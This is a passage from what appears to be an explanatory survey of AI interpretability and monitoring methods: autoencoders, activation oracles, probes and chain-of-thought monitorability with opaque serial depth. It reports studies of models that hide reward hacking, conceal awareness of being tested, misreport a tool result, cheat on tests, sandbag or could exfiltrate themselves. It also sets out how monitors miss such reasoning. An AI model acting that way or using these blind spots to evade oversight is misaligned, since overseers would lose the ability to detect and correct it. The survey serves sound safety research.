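The reconstruction ĥ never matches h exactly, and the model's later layers read all of h, including the error e = h − ĥ. A monitor that reads only the features therefore doesn't see everything those layers receive, even if it covers every position. Reconstruction quality is usually measured as the share of variance explained, which can make e look smaller than it is. If the features explain 90% of the variance, the error still has a typical length of √0.1, or 32%, of the typical distance between h and its average. The training objective also prioritizes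 whatever accounts for a lot of variance, so training may leave a rare fact that takes up a single bit in e.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists several problems with the features themselves: some never become active, some are duplicates, some take over part of another feature's cases, and training from different random numbers produces different dictionaries.

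*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) included sparse autoencoders in an auditing experiment. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal what it was doing. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes with chocolate. An AI agent then used different sets of tools to look for the common cause of the model's odd behaviour.

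Sparse autoencoders did not reliably improve the agent's success rate with any set of tools. They found features for individual habits, such as the chocolate, but none for the idea of exploiting a reward model. The researchers had trained this autoencoder on general text. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed when its training text left out the documents that described the flaws. An autoencoder may therefore lack a feature for a concept that was rare in its training data, even if that concept matters a great deal in the model under investigation.

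### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's vectors as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) put a placeholder token into the oracle's prompt for each vector v they wanted to ask about. After the oracle's second layer, they rescaled v to the length of the oracle's own vector h at that position and added it to h, giving h + |h|·v/|v|. The rest of the prompt was an ordinary question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

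The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about hidden instructions to the model, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the point where the vector came from. The oracles were then tested on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of four auditing tasks. However, they often guessed wrong, and they gave an answer even when they had little evidence.

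Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, filtered out many of the guesses by checking whether repeated answers agreed. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers and accepted a word only if at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the accepted words were right, but only 19.4% of the items produced an accepted word. The researchers also warn about text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the vectors and answers from that text. Such an answer may be correct, but a monitor with the transcript could get it without the vectors.

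### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describes a vector without needing a question. It consists of two language models, both initially copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a vector h and writes a description z of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a vector R(z). Training minimises the average of

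|h − R(z)|²,

after scaling all vectors to length 1. At each step, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to get closer to h from those descriptions.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even in English. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by Claude, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The finished versions explained 60% to 80% of the variance, so they too leave some of it unexplained.

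In the auditing experiment, agents with this tool could find the hidden cause even without access to the model's training data. When the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, the descriptions often identified this as a known reward-model bias. Anthropic has also used the method before releasing models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 to look for signs that the model represented its situation as a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the descriptions indicated a test. More than 5% of responses showed such signs on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its written text. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) also showed such signs, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

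The researchers had no independent record of what the model represented, so they checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It rose when they added to the residual stream a vector associated with being tested, fell when they subtracted that vector, and tended to fall when they rewrote the test prompts to look more realistic. These results support using the measure to compare tests, but they don't show that a reading of 20% corresponds to any particular degree of suspicion.

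The most recent evaluation, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026), tested how well Qwen3-8B, a small open model, could guess the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen was given either the text or descriptions of the vectors it had produced while reading the text. It guessed better from the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of the question. The vectors evidently contained information that Qwen did not report when asked directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone, so for questions like these, monitoring might work better with a stronger model reading the transcript.

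### Invented details

The descriptions contain many details that are not in the text. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They split each description into individual claims and had another language model check each one against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. Yet a language model that was given only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

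One of their examples helps explain how both can be true. The source text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description says his real name is Kristopher Ellis, then that his last name is Scott Gellell, then that his full name is Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the description makes clear that the text is about someone's real name, and the last two sound a little like Grizzell. The reconstructor can use such hints, and training rewards whatever helps the reconstructor.

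The share of unsupported claims doesn't directly measure how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. If a model has inferred that a user is Russian but the text doesn't say so, a correct description of that inference would count as unsupported. Claims about such inferences are also the ones an auditor most wants to check.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check the descriptions in several ways. They compare claims with the original text where possible, and trust general themes more than names or quotations. They look for claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, since those were more often true. They also delete a claim and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. On average, deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. To test whether the two models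 had developed a private code, they paraphrase the descriptions, translate them into French and shuffle their points. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

An independent test suggests that good reconstruction is weak evidence for any one claim in a description. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the reconstructor of one released model as a judge. It ranked the right description above a description of another conversation's vector in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that is about one and a half standard errors above chance. The test covered only claims that the conversation itself could settle, which should be the easy ones.

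Directly rewarding accuracy helps to some extent. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude score the claims against the text during a short final phase of training, and the share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague.

For important findings, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evidence outside the descriptions. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the first Russian word appeared. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

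### What a clear reading is worth

Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is an attack request, and the windowed probe scans a million short prompts. At the rates in the table, it flags about 91 of the 100 attack requests and about 7,000 of the harmless prompts. A flagged prompt has about a 1 in 78 chance of being an attack request. The flag is strong evidence, since it raises the probability more than a hundredfold, but most flagged prompts are still harmless.

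Now suppose the plain linear probe reads a long prompt and does not flag it. The probe passes 99.5% of harmless long prompts and 99.13% of attacks, so the probability of an attack is still almost exactly 1 in 10,000. The lack of a flag is almost no evidence that the prompt is harmless, but someone who did not know the probe's record on long prompts could easily find it reassuring.

A reader of the wrong form can miss information that is in the vectors. In the cat-and-dog model, attention in layer 1 brings both words together at the second position, and the feed-forward block then compares them. Between these two steps, the vector has +1 or −1 in each of its first two slots, and the two numbers together determine whether the words match. No linear probe can get more than three of the four cases right, because the two matching pairs lie at opposite corners of a square and a weighted sum can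 only separate the corners with a straight line. A reader that multiplied the two numbers would get all four right.

Training can also bias a reader towards one answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles built on Qwen tended to answer "No" whatever the question. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), one oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers ranked the cases by comparing the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No", a randomly chosen sycophantic case ranked above a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one 83% of the time.

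The information may also be elsewhere in the cut. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last vector and 2.10 when it received the last 50. The layer also matters. In the audit of the model with a hidden objective, autoencoders at a layer just before the middle produced terms about reward models, while others two-thirds of the way up did not. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the descriptions showed this suspicion, because they covered 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand and usually missed the relevant passage.

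Reading everything with a natural language autoencoder would avoid that problem, but each vector requires a description of about 500 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the vectors over a stretch of text and describing the average. This made it easier to detect signs that Qwen had made up a result, which lasted for the whole invented passage, but harder to detect secret words, which showed up mainly at one token.

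A monitor can miss deception if it reads the residual stream too early. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 as if the tool had returned it. Text descriptions of the residual stream mentioned deception at the token where the model gave the false report, but not at the tokens before it, possibly because the model had not yet computed anything related to deception.

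Finally, training a model against any of these readers can make them less reliable.

### Information the model does not use

The opposite mistake is to find information in the stream and conclude that it explains the model's behaviour. A probe or a translation into text shows only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. In the cat-and-dog model after layer 1, changing the slot for the previous word doesn't affect the answer, but changing the sign of the comparison turns "yes" into "no".

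In a real model, the equivalent of a slot is usually a direction, such as a probe's weight vector w. Researchers can erase what lies along it by replacing h with

h − (w·h/|w|²)·w.

The probe then gives the same score for every input. If the model's behaviour changes, it was using something along that direction. If nothing changes, the model either did not use the information or had another copy of it, perhaps at another position. Researchers can also add a multiple of w to h (called steering) or copy in values from another run.

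*A necessity check for linear safety probes*, a forum post, argues that detecting a behaviour, steering against it and erasing it are separate tasks, and that one direction often cannot do all three. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), for example, probes could detect when a model was likely to state something false, but steering with them did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. Such a probe can still be useful for holding back answers, which requires only reliable detection, but it would be a poor guide to what went wrong.

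Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their reconstructor to test descriptions in this way. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference between the vectors to the residual stream at that one token. The rhyme changed as intended in about half the attempts, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

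Pushing the model towards "mouse" in that experiment might make it write the word whether or not it had been planning a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. This increased odd answers more than steering with a random vector did. Since the edit did not mention odd numbers, this is better evidence that the model was using what the description said about the reward.

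An intervention of this kind tests an explanation's causal claims, while a reconstruction score does not. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls an explanation faithful only if the state plays the role that the explanation gives it. A description can help the reconstructor find the right vector and still be wrong about what the vector does.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested how much residual-stream readers reveal about the causes of a model's behaviour in ordinary use. They collected examples of unexpected behaviour from open models and measured how it changed when they edited the prompt. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

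Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether an edit would change a particular behaviour. In some runs it had only the transcript, and in others it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models it was asked about. The tools changed some of its answers, but they misled it about as often as they helped. Their output almost always mentioned both the thing the edit would change and the behaviour. But when the edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output described one as causing the other in only 0.6% of cases.

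## Why long reasoning must pass through written tokens

Tools for translating the residual stream into words are still unreliable, but a chain of thought is already in words. It is also worth monitoring because, in a standard transformer, a result can return to the first layer only if the model writes it as a token.

A model with 60 layers might work something out in layer 50 while processing the hundredth token. At the two-hundredth token, only layers 51 to 60 can fetch the result through attention, because each layer can read only what the layers below it computed. If the model writes nothing about the result, it can apply at most ten more layers of computation to it, however long the text becomes. If it writes the result down, the next forward pass starts from that token and can apply all 60 layers to it.

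Inside the model, every connection leads one layer up, either at the same position or from an earlier position to a later one. A chain of computations in which each builds on the last can therefore span at most the model's 60 layers, however long the text is, unless it passes through a written token. Each token the model writes allows another 60 layers, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens raises the limit to about 600,000.

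Steps are serial if each needs the result of the one before, and parallel if they can run at the same time. The limit in this argument applies only to serial steps.

### The externalized reasoning property

Korbak and colleagues develop this argument into what they call the externalized reasoning property. When a task is hard enough, a transformer has to keep its intermediate results in its chain of thought, and people can normally understand what it writes there. The need to write results down comes from the architecture, but their readability depends on habits the model learned from human text, which further training could undo.

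The first part of the claim depends on which tasks count as hard enough. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Korbak defines these as tasks an agent could not complete without a chain of thought. That makes the claim true of any model by definition, so it is informative only if there is an independent way to identify those tasks. Researchers could calculate how much serial computation a model can do between two tokens, or test what models can do when they are not allowed to write out their reasoning.

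Korbak and colleagues note that the property guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. The text might contain the harmless part while the incriminating part happens inside the forward passes. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think sabotage probably does, as does a model copying its own weights to an outside server, because both take planning and evasion. Other dangerous actions may take little thought, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes work. They also expect that as models learn to do more within a forward pass, fewer tasks will require them to write out their reasoning.

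"Chain of Thought Monitorability" distinguishes the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. Models often write out reasoning they could have done silently, and this lets monitors catch real misbehaviour. But a model could lose this habit, for instance if training penalises long chains of thought or if the model learns that a monitor reads them. On tasks where writing is optional, a transcript with no sign of misbehaviour is therefore only weak evidence that the model is safe.

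### Tokens as the model's state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, describe what the tokens do for the model, leaving aside how they read to a person. They treat each forward pass as a function M that takes the whole text so far, S(k), and returns one token. Appending that token gives the next text:

S(k+1) = S(k) ⊕ M(S(k)).

The text is then the only thing that lasts from one step to the next. The key-value cache is no exception, since the model could rebuild it from the text. (M also includes the random seed, which settles what the sampler picks.)

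Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard while their memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They might do several calculations in their head and write only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else knows. An onlooker sees everything that survives each reset, but misses the mental calculations and may misread the abbreviations.

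Their main example is a program that lists the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems: 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program computes each number from all the earlier ones:

C(n) = C(0)·C(n−1) + C(1)·C(n−2) + … + C(n−1)·C(0), with C(0) = 1.

The sixth number is therefore 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 = 42. At each step the program reads the list, appends one number and discards everything else, so the list is its complete state.

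The list still doesn't show everything the program did. Another program could write the same list but get from 14 to 42 by multiplying by 3, because each Catalan number is 2(2n−1)/(n+1) times the previous one, and this factor is 3 for n = 5. A third program could compute two numbers at each step and write only the second, so its list would be 1, 5, 42 and would omit half of its results.

A reader may also misunderstand what the program writes. Suppose the program adds 10 to every number before writing it and subtracts 10 after reading it. The list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program works as well as before. A monitor reading the list would see everything the program carries forward but mistake it for a different sequence. Levy and colleagues argue that, similarly, a model's sentence "I need to reconsider this approach" might be code for something unrelated to reconsidering.

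The example proves that such codes are possible, but not that models use them. Somebody designed the program that adds 10, whereas a language model would have to learn its code despite habits formed by training on an enormous amount of ordinary text. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that this training may push models to use words in their usual sense. Finding out whether models use such codes requires experiments on what the text reveals, because their architecture doesn't settle it.

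### Counting the steps between tokens

Brown-Cohen and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, use circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory, to describe how much a model can do between two tokens. Counting layers gives only a rough answer, because "layer" has no fixed meaning and an attention block does more than a single multiplication.

A circuit breaks a computation down into gates. In their version, a gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can run at the same time, so depth is the time the computation would take with unlimited processors. The depth of a neural network f is

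depth(f) = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes f,

where the size of the circuit may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters in the network. Without a size limit, an enormous table of all possible inputs and their outputs would count as a shallow circuit for almost anything.

Opaque serial depth is the largest value of this measure for any stretch of computation between readable points. In a standard language model, the readable points are the input tokens and every token the model generates.

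Finding the shallowest circuit for a large model is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound. The algorithm finds one as follows:

1. Start at a readable point and trace back through the operations that produced it.
2. Charge 1 for an operation on one or two numbers. Charge log₂ n, rounded up, for a sum of n numbers, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the pairs, and so on.
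3. At each operation, add its charge to the largest total among its inputs.
4. Stop at the previous readable points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies ReLU, which replaces a negative result with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Depth |
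|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

The first layer has nothing to add up because there is only one input. The later sums have four terms each, which take two rounds of pairing. With 4,096 neurons per layer instead of four, each of these sums would take 12 rounds and the total depth would be 29. Making the network about a thousand times wider would therefore only roughly triple its depth.

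The same method gives bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at its maximum text length:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The length of the text has little effect on the bound. For the largest model, the bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20. Calculating these bounds by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes a bound from a model's code within seconds. Its bounds for the four models are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some shortcuts.

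They also used the program on a mixture-of-experts model with about as many active parameters as Gemma 3 12B, and got a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma. They conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth than designs that run all their parameters on every token. But their example also had 28 layers instead of 48 and a text length of only 512 tokens, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts.

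### Which points count as readable

The result depends heavily on which points one marks as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that partly to judgement. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, have since proposed a stricter rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. A point in the computation counts only if it meets three conditions:

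- In pretraining, the model learned to produce material there that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The model can output only tokens that got their meaning from that training. This excludes raw vectors, blends of several tokens and newly invented symbols.
- Nobody has altered the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data.

The third condition closes a loophole. A developer could take the model's final vector after each pass, turn it into a paragraph with a natural language autoencoder, turn the paragraph back into a vector and feed that into the next pass. Every step would go through English text, but training would have shaped that text to reconstruct vectors, so its actual meaning might be very different from its apparent one.

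Ordinary reinforcement learning does not violate the rule, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. Sheffield and colleagues chose this so that a company can calculate the depth from the architecture, the training plan and the intended way of running the model before it spends money on training. They considered requiring the text to stay legible, but worried that companies would then train their models to write clear English that no longer reflected the reasoning. Their measure therefore shows how much computation fits between tokens, but not whether anyone can understand the tokens.

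For a model that reasons in text, an entire session has the same depth as one forward pass at full length. This holds even if the model replaces a long transcript with a written summary, keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other models. The depth would increase if the model stored memories as vectors or had an architecture that fed vectors back into it.

Sheffield and colleagues also changed the gates. Theirs can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit may contain up to 10²⁶ of them. One gate can now multiply two numbers by fixed weights, add the products and apply ReLU. The bound for the same model, Gemma 3 1B, falls from 4,490 to 1,954, so depths from the two papers are not comparable. The small network's depth drops from 9 to 1 because it has a single input, and one of the new gates can compute any function of that input. Large models have far too many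 inputs for a few gates to handle this way.

For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the new measure is approximately

L · (4·log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with each logarithm rounded up. Most of the depth comes from sums. In each layer, the longest path goes through four sums whose length grows with the width of the model, which gives 4·log₂ d. Attention adds up contributions from every position, which gives log₂ S. The 17 covers shorter sums and single operations. For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the detailed count.

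Consider a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and room for 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷):

60 · (4·13 + 17 + 17) = 60 · 86 = 5,160.

Doubling the width would add 240 gates to the longest chain of dependent steps the model can run between written tokens, doubling the text length would add 60, and doubling the number of layers would add 5,160. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, a chain could pass through as many as 51.6 million gates in total, but at most 5,160 in a row without a written token.

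These figures have grown slowly. According to Sheffield and colleagues, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will increase by about 22% a year, doubling every three to four years.

Depth can also count steps that don't matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth, mainly because of the matrix B that mixes its four streams. The model repeats a small normalisation many times to make each row and column of B add up to 1. This adds about 100 to the depth twice in each of 61 layers, or about 12,200 in total. But each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not hide any reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps a flaw in their definition. They are more concerned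 about Kimi K3, because the recurrent layers that raise its depth do learned computation.

### Wide searches need no text

A task that looks serial can still have a parallel shortcut. Suppose each of 5,000 people on a list names one other person, and a model must start with Anna and follow the names 1,024 times. Following them one at a time takes 1,024 serial steps. But the model could first look up, for everyone at once, who was named by the person they named. This gives a new list showing whom each person reaches in two steps. Repeating the lookup on the new list gives four steps, then eight, and ten rounds are enough for 1,024. Attention is good at such lookups, so a model with a few dozen layers could in principle do all ten rounds in one forward pass and write only the final name.

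In a standard transformer, attention works only backwards, so when the model processes people early in the list, it cannot look up those who come later. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that blank tokens after the text can remove this restriction without adding layers. These tokens give the model extra positions to work at, all of them after the full list.

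They also prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers, given a number of blank tokens that grows polynomially with the input length, can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size whose gates can take a majority vote over any number of inputs. Padding therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) reaches a matching conclusion and describes blank tokens as a source of wider parallel computation that remains strictly less powerful than a chain of thought.

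Most complexity theorists believe that ordinary computers can efficiently solve some problems that no shallow circuit of reasonable size can. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning a series of actions whose outcomes are partly random. If the theorists are right, no amount of parallel work in a forward pass of fixed depth will solve large problems of this kind. However, the theorems concern idealised transformers and inputs that grow without limit, so a developer can't use them to work out how large a planning problem a particular 60-layer model could handle without writing out its reasoning.

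Parallel computation can also be enough for things that matter for monitoring. A model can judge whether it is being tested by gathering clues from across the prompt at once and weighing them in a few layers. This fits the results for Claude Opus 4.6. On several evaluations, descriptions of its residual stream suggested that it was aware of being tested, though it never mentioned a test. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) gives more direct evidence of computation that isn't written out. Many leading models answered better after meaningless filler tokens that were the same for every question.

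### Harm that takes little reasoning

The argument is most useful against harm that requires a long plan. A model that wanted to start an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company would have to find a machine, get access, avoid the logs and revise its plan whenever something failed. Sheffield and colleagues expect many of the most worrying actions to require this kind of planning, and a model of low depth would have to do some of it in text. But a coding agent needs no plan to leave out one security check. It may recognise the opportunity and take it within a single forward pass, while its chain of thought accurately describes its work on the rest of the program.

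A model may also follow a long plan that it learned in training instead of reasoning it out at the time. Training is itself an enormous serial computation, and its results can be stored in the weights. A person who has memorised a chess opening doesn't have to calculate it at the board, and a model that has learned a strategy in training may be able to follow it without deriving it in text. Sheffield and colleagues leave training out of their measure because including it would give every model an extremely large depth. They do warn that distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, might give a model of low depth skills it could not have developed itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought, if it learns from a deeper model. They suggest that companies disclose when they train on the outputs of models with high depth.

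Tools are another way around the limit. A model can write a short program and have a computer run it for a billion serial steps. The measure does not count the computer as part of the AI system, so these steps don't increase the depth. The program and its output still pass through text, but a monitor would have to understand what the program computes, which can be much harder than following an argument in English.

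### What models can do without writing

An upper bound on depth rules out computations that are too long, but a model may still fail at ones that fit. Baherwani and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, without a chain of thought. After ten worked examples, it multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time. On problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations, it got almost nothing right. Multiplying two numbers involves many small products that a model can compute in parallel, while each nested operation needs the result of the one before it. Seven operations is also far fewer than the thousands of gates that depth bounds allow, so a model's actual ability can be far below its ceiling.

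A model's ability can rise towards the ceiling without any change in depth. Researchers have trained models to do in one forward pass several steps of reasoning that they previously wrote out, and Sheffield and colleagues note that this leaves their measure unchanged. A developer who tracked only depth would miss that the later model needed to write less.

A model's time horizon is usually the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) empirically estimates this horizon for leading models that have to answer without written reasoning. In principle, a developer could compare this estimate with the time a person would need to plan a particular kind of sabotage. If the planning takes days and the model's horizon without written reasoning is minutes, much of the planning would probably have to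 appear in the text.

That comparison depends on getting models to show what they can do. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model told to answer immediately may not try hard, or may deliberately do badly. Fine-tuning it on similar tasks would help, but too much fine-tuning can teach it new abilities. There is no standard amount of fine-tuning, and for a new architecture it may not be clear which methods are fair. The test also requires a finished model, while a company can calculate depth in advance.

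Human working time is also an imperfect measure of how much serial reasoning a task requires. A person may need a whole day to check a thousand contracts for one missing clause, because people read one page at a time. A model can examine many pages in parallel, so the same task may require very little serial reasoning. But a short proof in which every line depends on the previous one may take a person ten minutes and still require too many serial steps for one forward pass.

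The 50% threshold also leaves out rare successes. A model that silently completes a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts has a horizon well below the length of that task. But if the model makes the attempt in a million sessions, the company running it should expect about a thousand successes, and the transcripts might contain no trace of the planning.

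## Experiments on whether necessary reasoning reveals what mattered

A standard transformer's architecture can force it to write out its reasoning, but that doesn't guarantee that a reader can tell from the text what influenced the answer. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argued that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor when they need the written text to reach the answer, and that text they don't need may only justify an answer they already had.

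Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found this division too coarse. In one experiment, information about a patient's sex affected a model's diagnosis. The model had to write out its reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but that reasoning almost never treated sex as relevant.

### Three kinds of test

Bürger and colleagues build on *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), whose tests several other studies have also adopted. The tests differ in what the monitor has to predict:

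- In an intervention test, researchers add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and check that it changes the model's behaviour. The monitor has to say whether the reasoning shows the influence.
- In a process test, the model solves problems whose solutions all go through known steps. The monitor has to find those steps in the reasoning. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses physics questions for this, with notes on which theorems lead to the answer.
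- In an outcome-property test, the monitor predicts something about the final answer, for example whether a program cheats, without seeing the answer.

A monitor that flagged everything would catch every case, so some of these tests also count false alarms. For outcome properties, *The First Few Tokens Matter* scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it flags by the share of harmless cases it leaves unflagged, and taking the square root. A monitor that flags 90% of real cases but leaves only 40% of harmless ones unflagged scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, and one that flags everything scores 0.

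Only the intervention test examines why a model did something, and for some risks that is the main question. Suppose a model deliberately fails a test of whether it could help build a weapon. Its wrong answers look like honest mistakes and are harmless in themselves, but the reason it gave them is dangerous.

### What "necessary" can mean

A model may need its chain of thought for a task but not for the specific thing a monitor is looking for. Bürger and colleagues therefore distinguish four levels of necessity. In their example, a model diagnoses a patient from symptoms, laboratory values and personal details, while a monitor tries to tell whether the patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

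| Level | Condition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model may not need the text at all | The case is easy enough to diagnose immediately, so the text may be a justification after the fact |
| 1 | The model needs the text to reach the answer | It has to convert the laboratory values into familiar units in writing, but can then take age into account in a single forward pass |
| 2 | The model needs the text to process the monitored property | Age slightly biases the written reasoning as it goes along, and the model could not add its influence separately at the end |
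| 3.m | The model needs at least m forward passes in a row that mainly serve the monitored property | It has to spend m consecutive passes working out what the patient's age implies |

A case that meets the condition for one level also meets those for all lower levels. Even at level 3.m, the model does not have to mention age. It has to run the passes, but it could write unrelated words while doing so, much as the models that Baherwani and colleagues tested used meaningless filler tokens.

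The same levels apply to misbehaviour. A coding model might cheat by writing the expected test results directly into its program. If the assignment is hard, the model may need a long chain of thought to discover that it can't solve it honestly, but copying in the results then takes no planning. The chain of thought is necessary for the task but not for the cheating, so the case is at level 1. A cheat that itself needed a long plan would be at level 3.m.

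### Scoring what the text leaves out

To judge whether a model's reasoning mentions an influence often enough, researchers first need to know how often the influence occurred. A language model samples its tokens at random, so its answer may change between runs of the same prompt, and researchers can't tell whether the influence affected any single response. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because removing one sentence from the prompt slightly shifts the token probabilities, and the two responses diverge after the first different token.

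Bürger and colleagues therefore compare large numbers of responses. Let p₁₁ be the probability that the model reasons its way to a particular target answer when an attribute is in the prompt, and p₀₁ the probability when it is not. Then

R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

is the smallest share of the target answers that the attribute must have influenced. (If the attribute makes the target answer less likely, R is 0.) Epidemiologists use the same quantity, which they call the excess fraction, to estimate how many cases of a disease would not have occurred without some exposure. The monitorability score is

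min(1, mention rate / R),

where the mention rate is the share of target answers whose reasoning uses the attribute as a reason.

Suppose that stating an attribute raises the probability of the target answer from 30% to 50%. Out of 1,000 responses with the attribute, 500 give the target answer, and about 300 would have done so anyway. At least 200 of the 500 therefore depended on the attribute, so R is 200/500 = 0.4. If only 20 of the 500 (4%) use the attribute as a reason, the score is 0.04/0.4 = 0.1.

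A high score is weaker evidence than a low one because R is only a minimum. A laboratory value might determine the diagnosis whenever it is available, while the model can still get half of the cases right without it by using other evidence. R is then 0.5 even though the value influenced every response, so a model that mentioned the value only half the time would get a perfect score.

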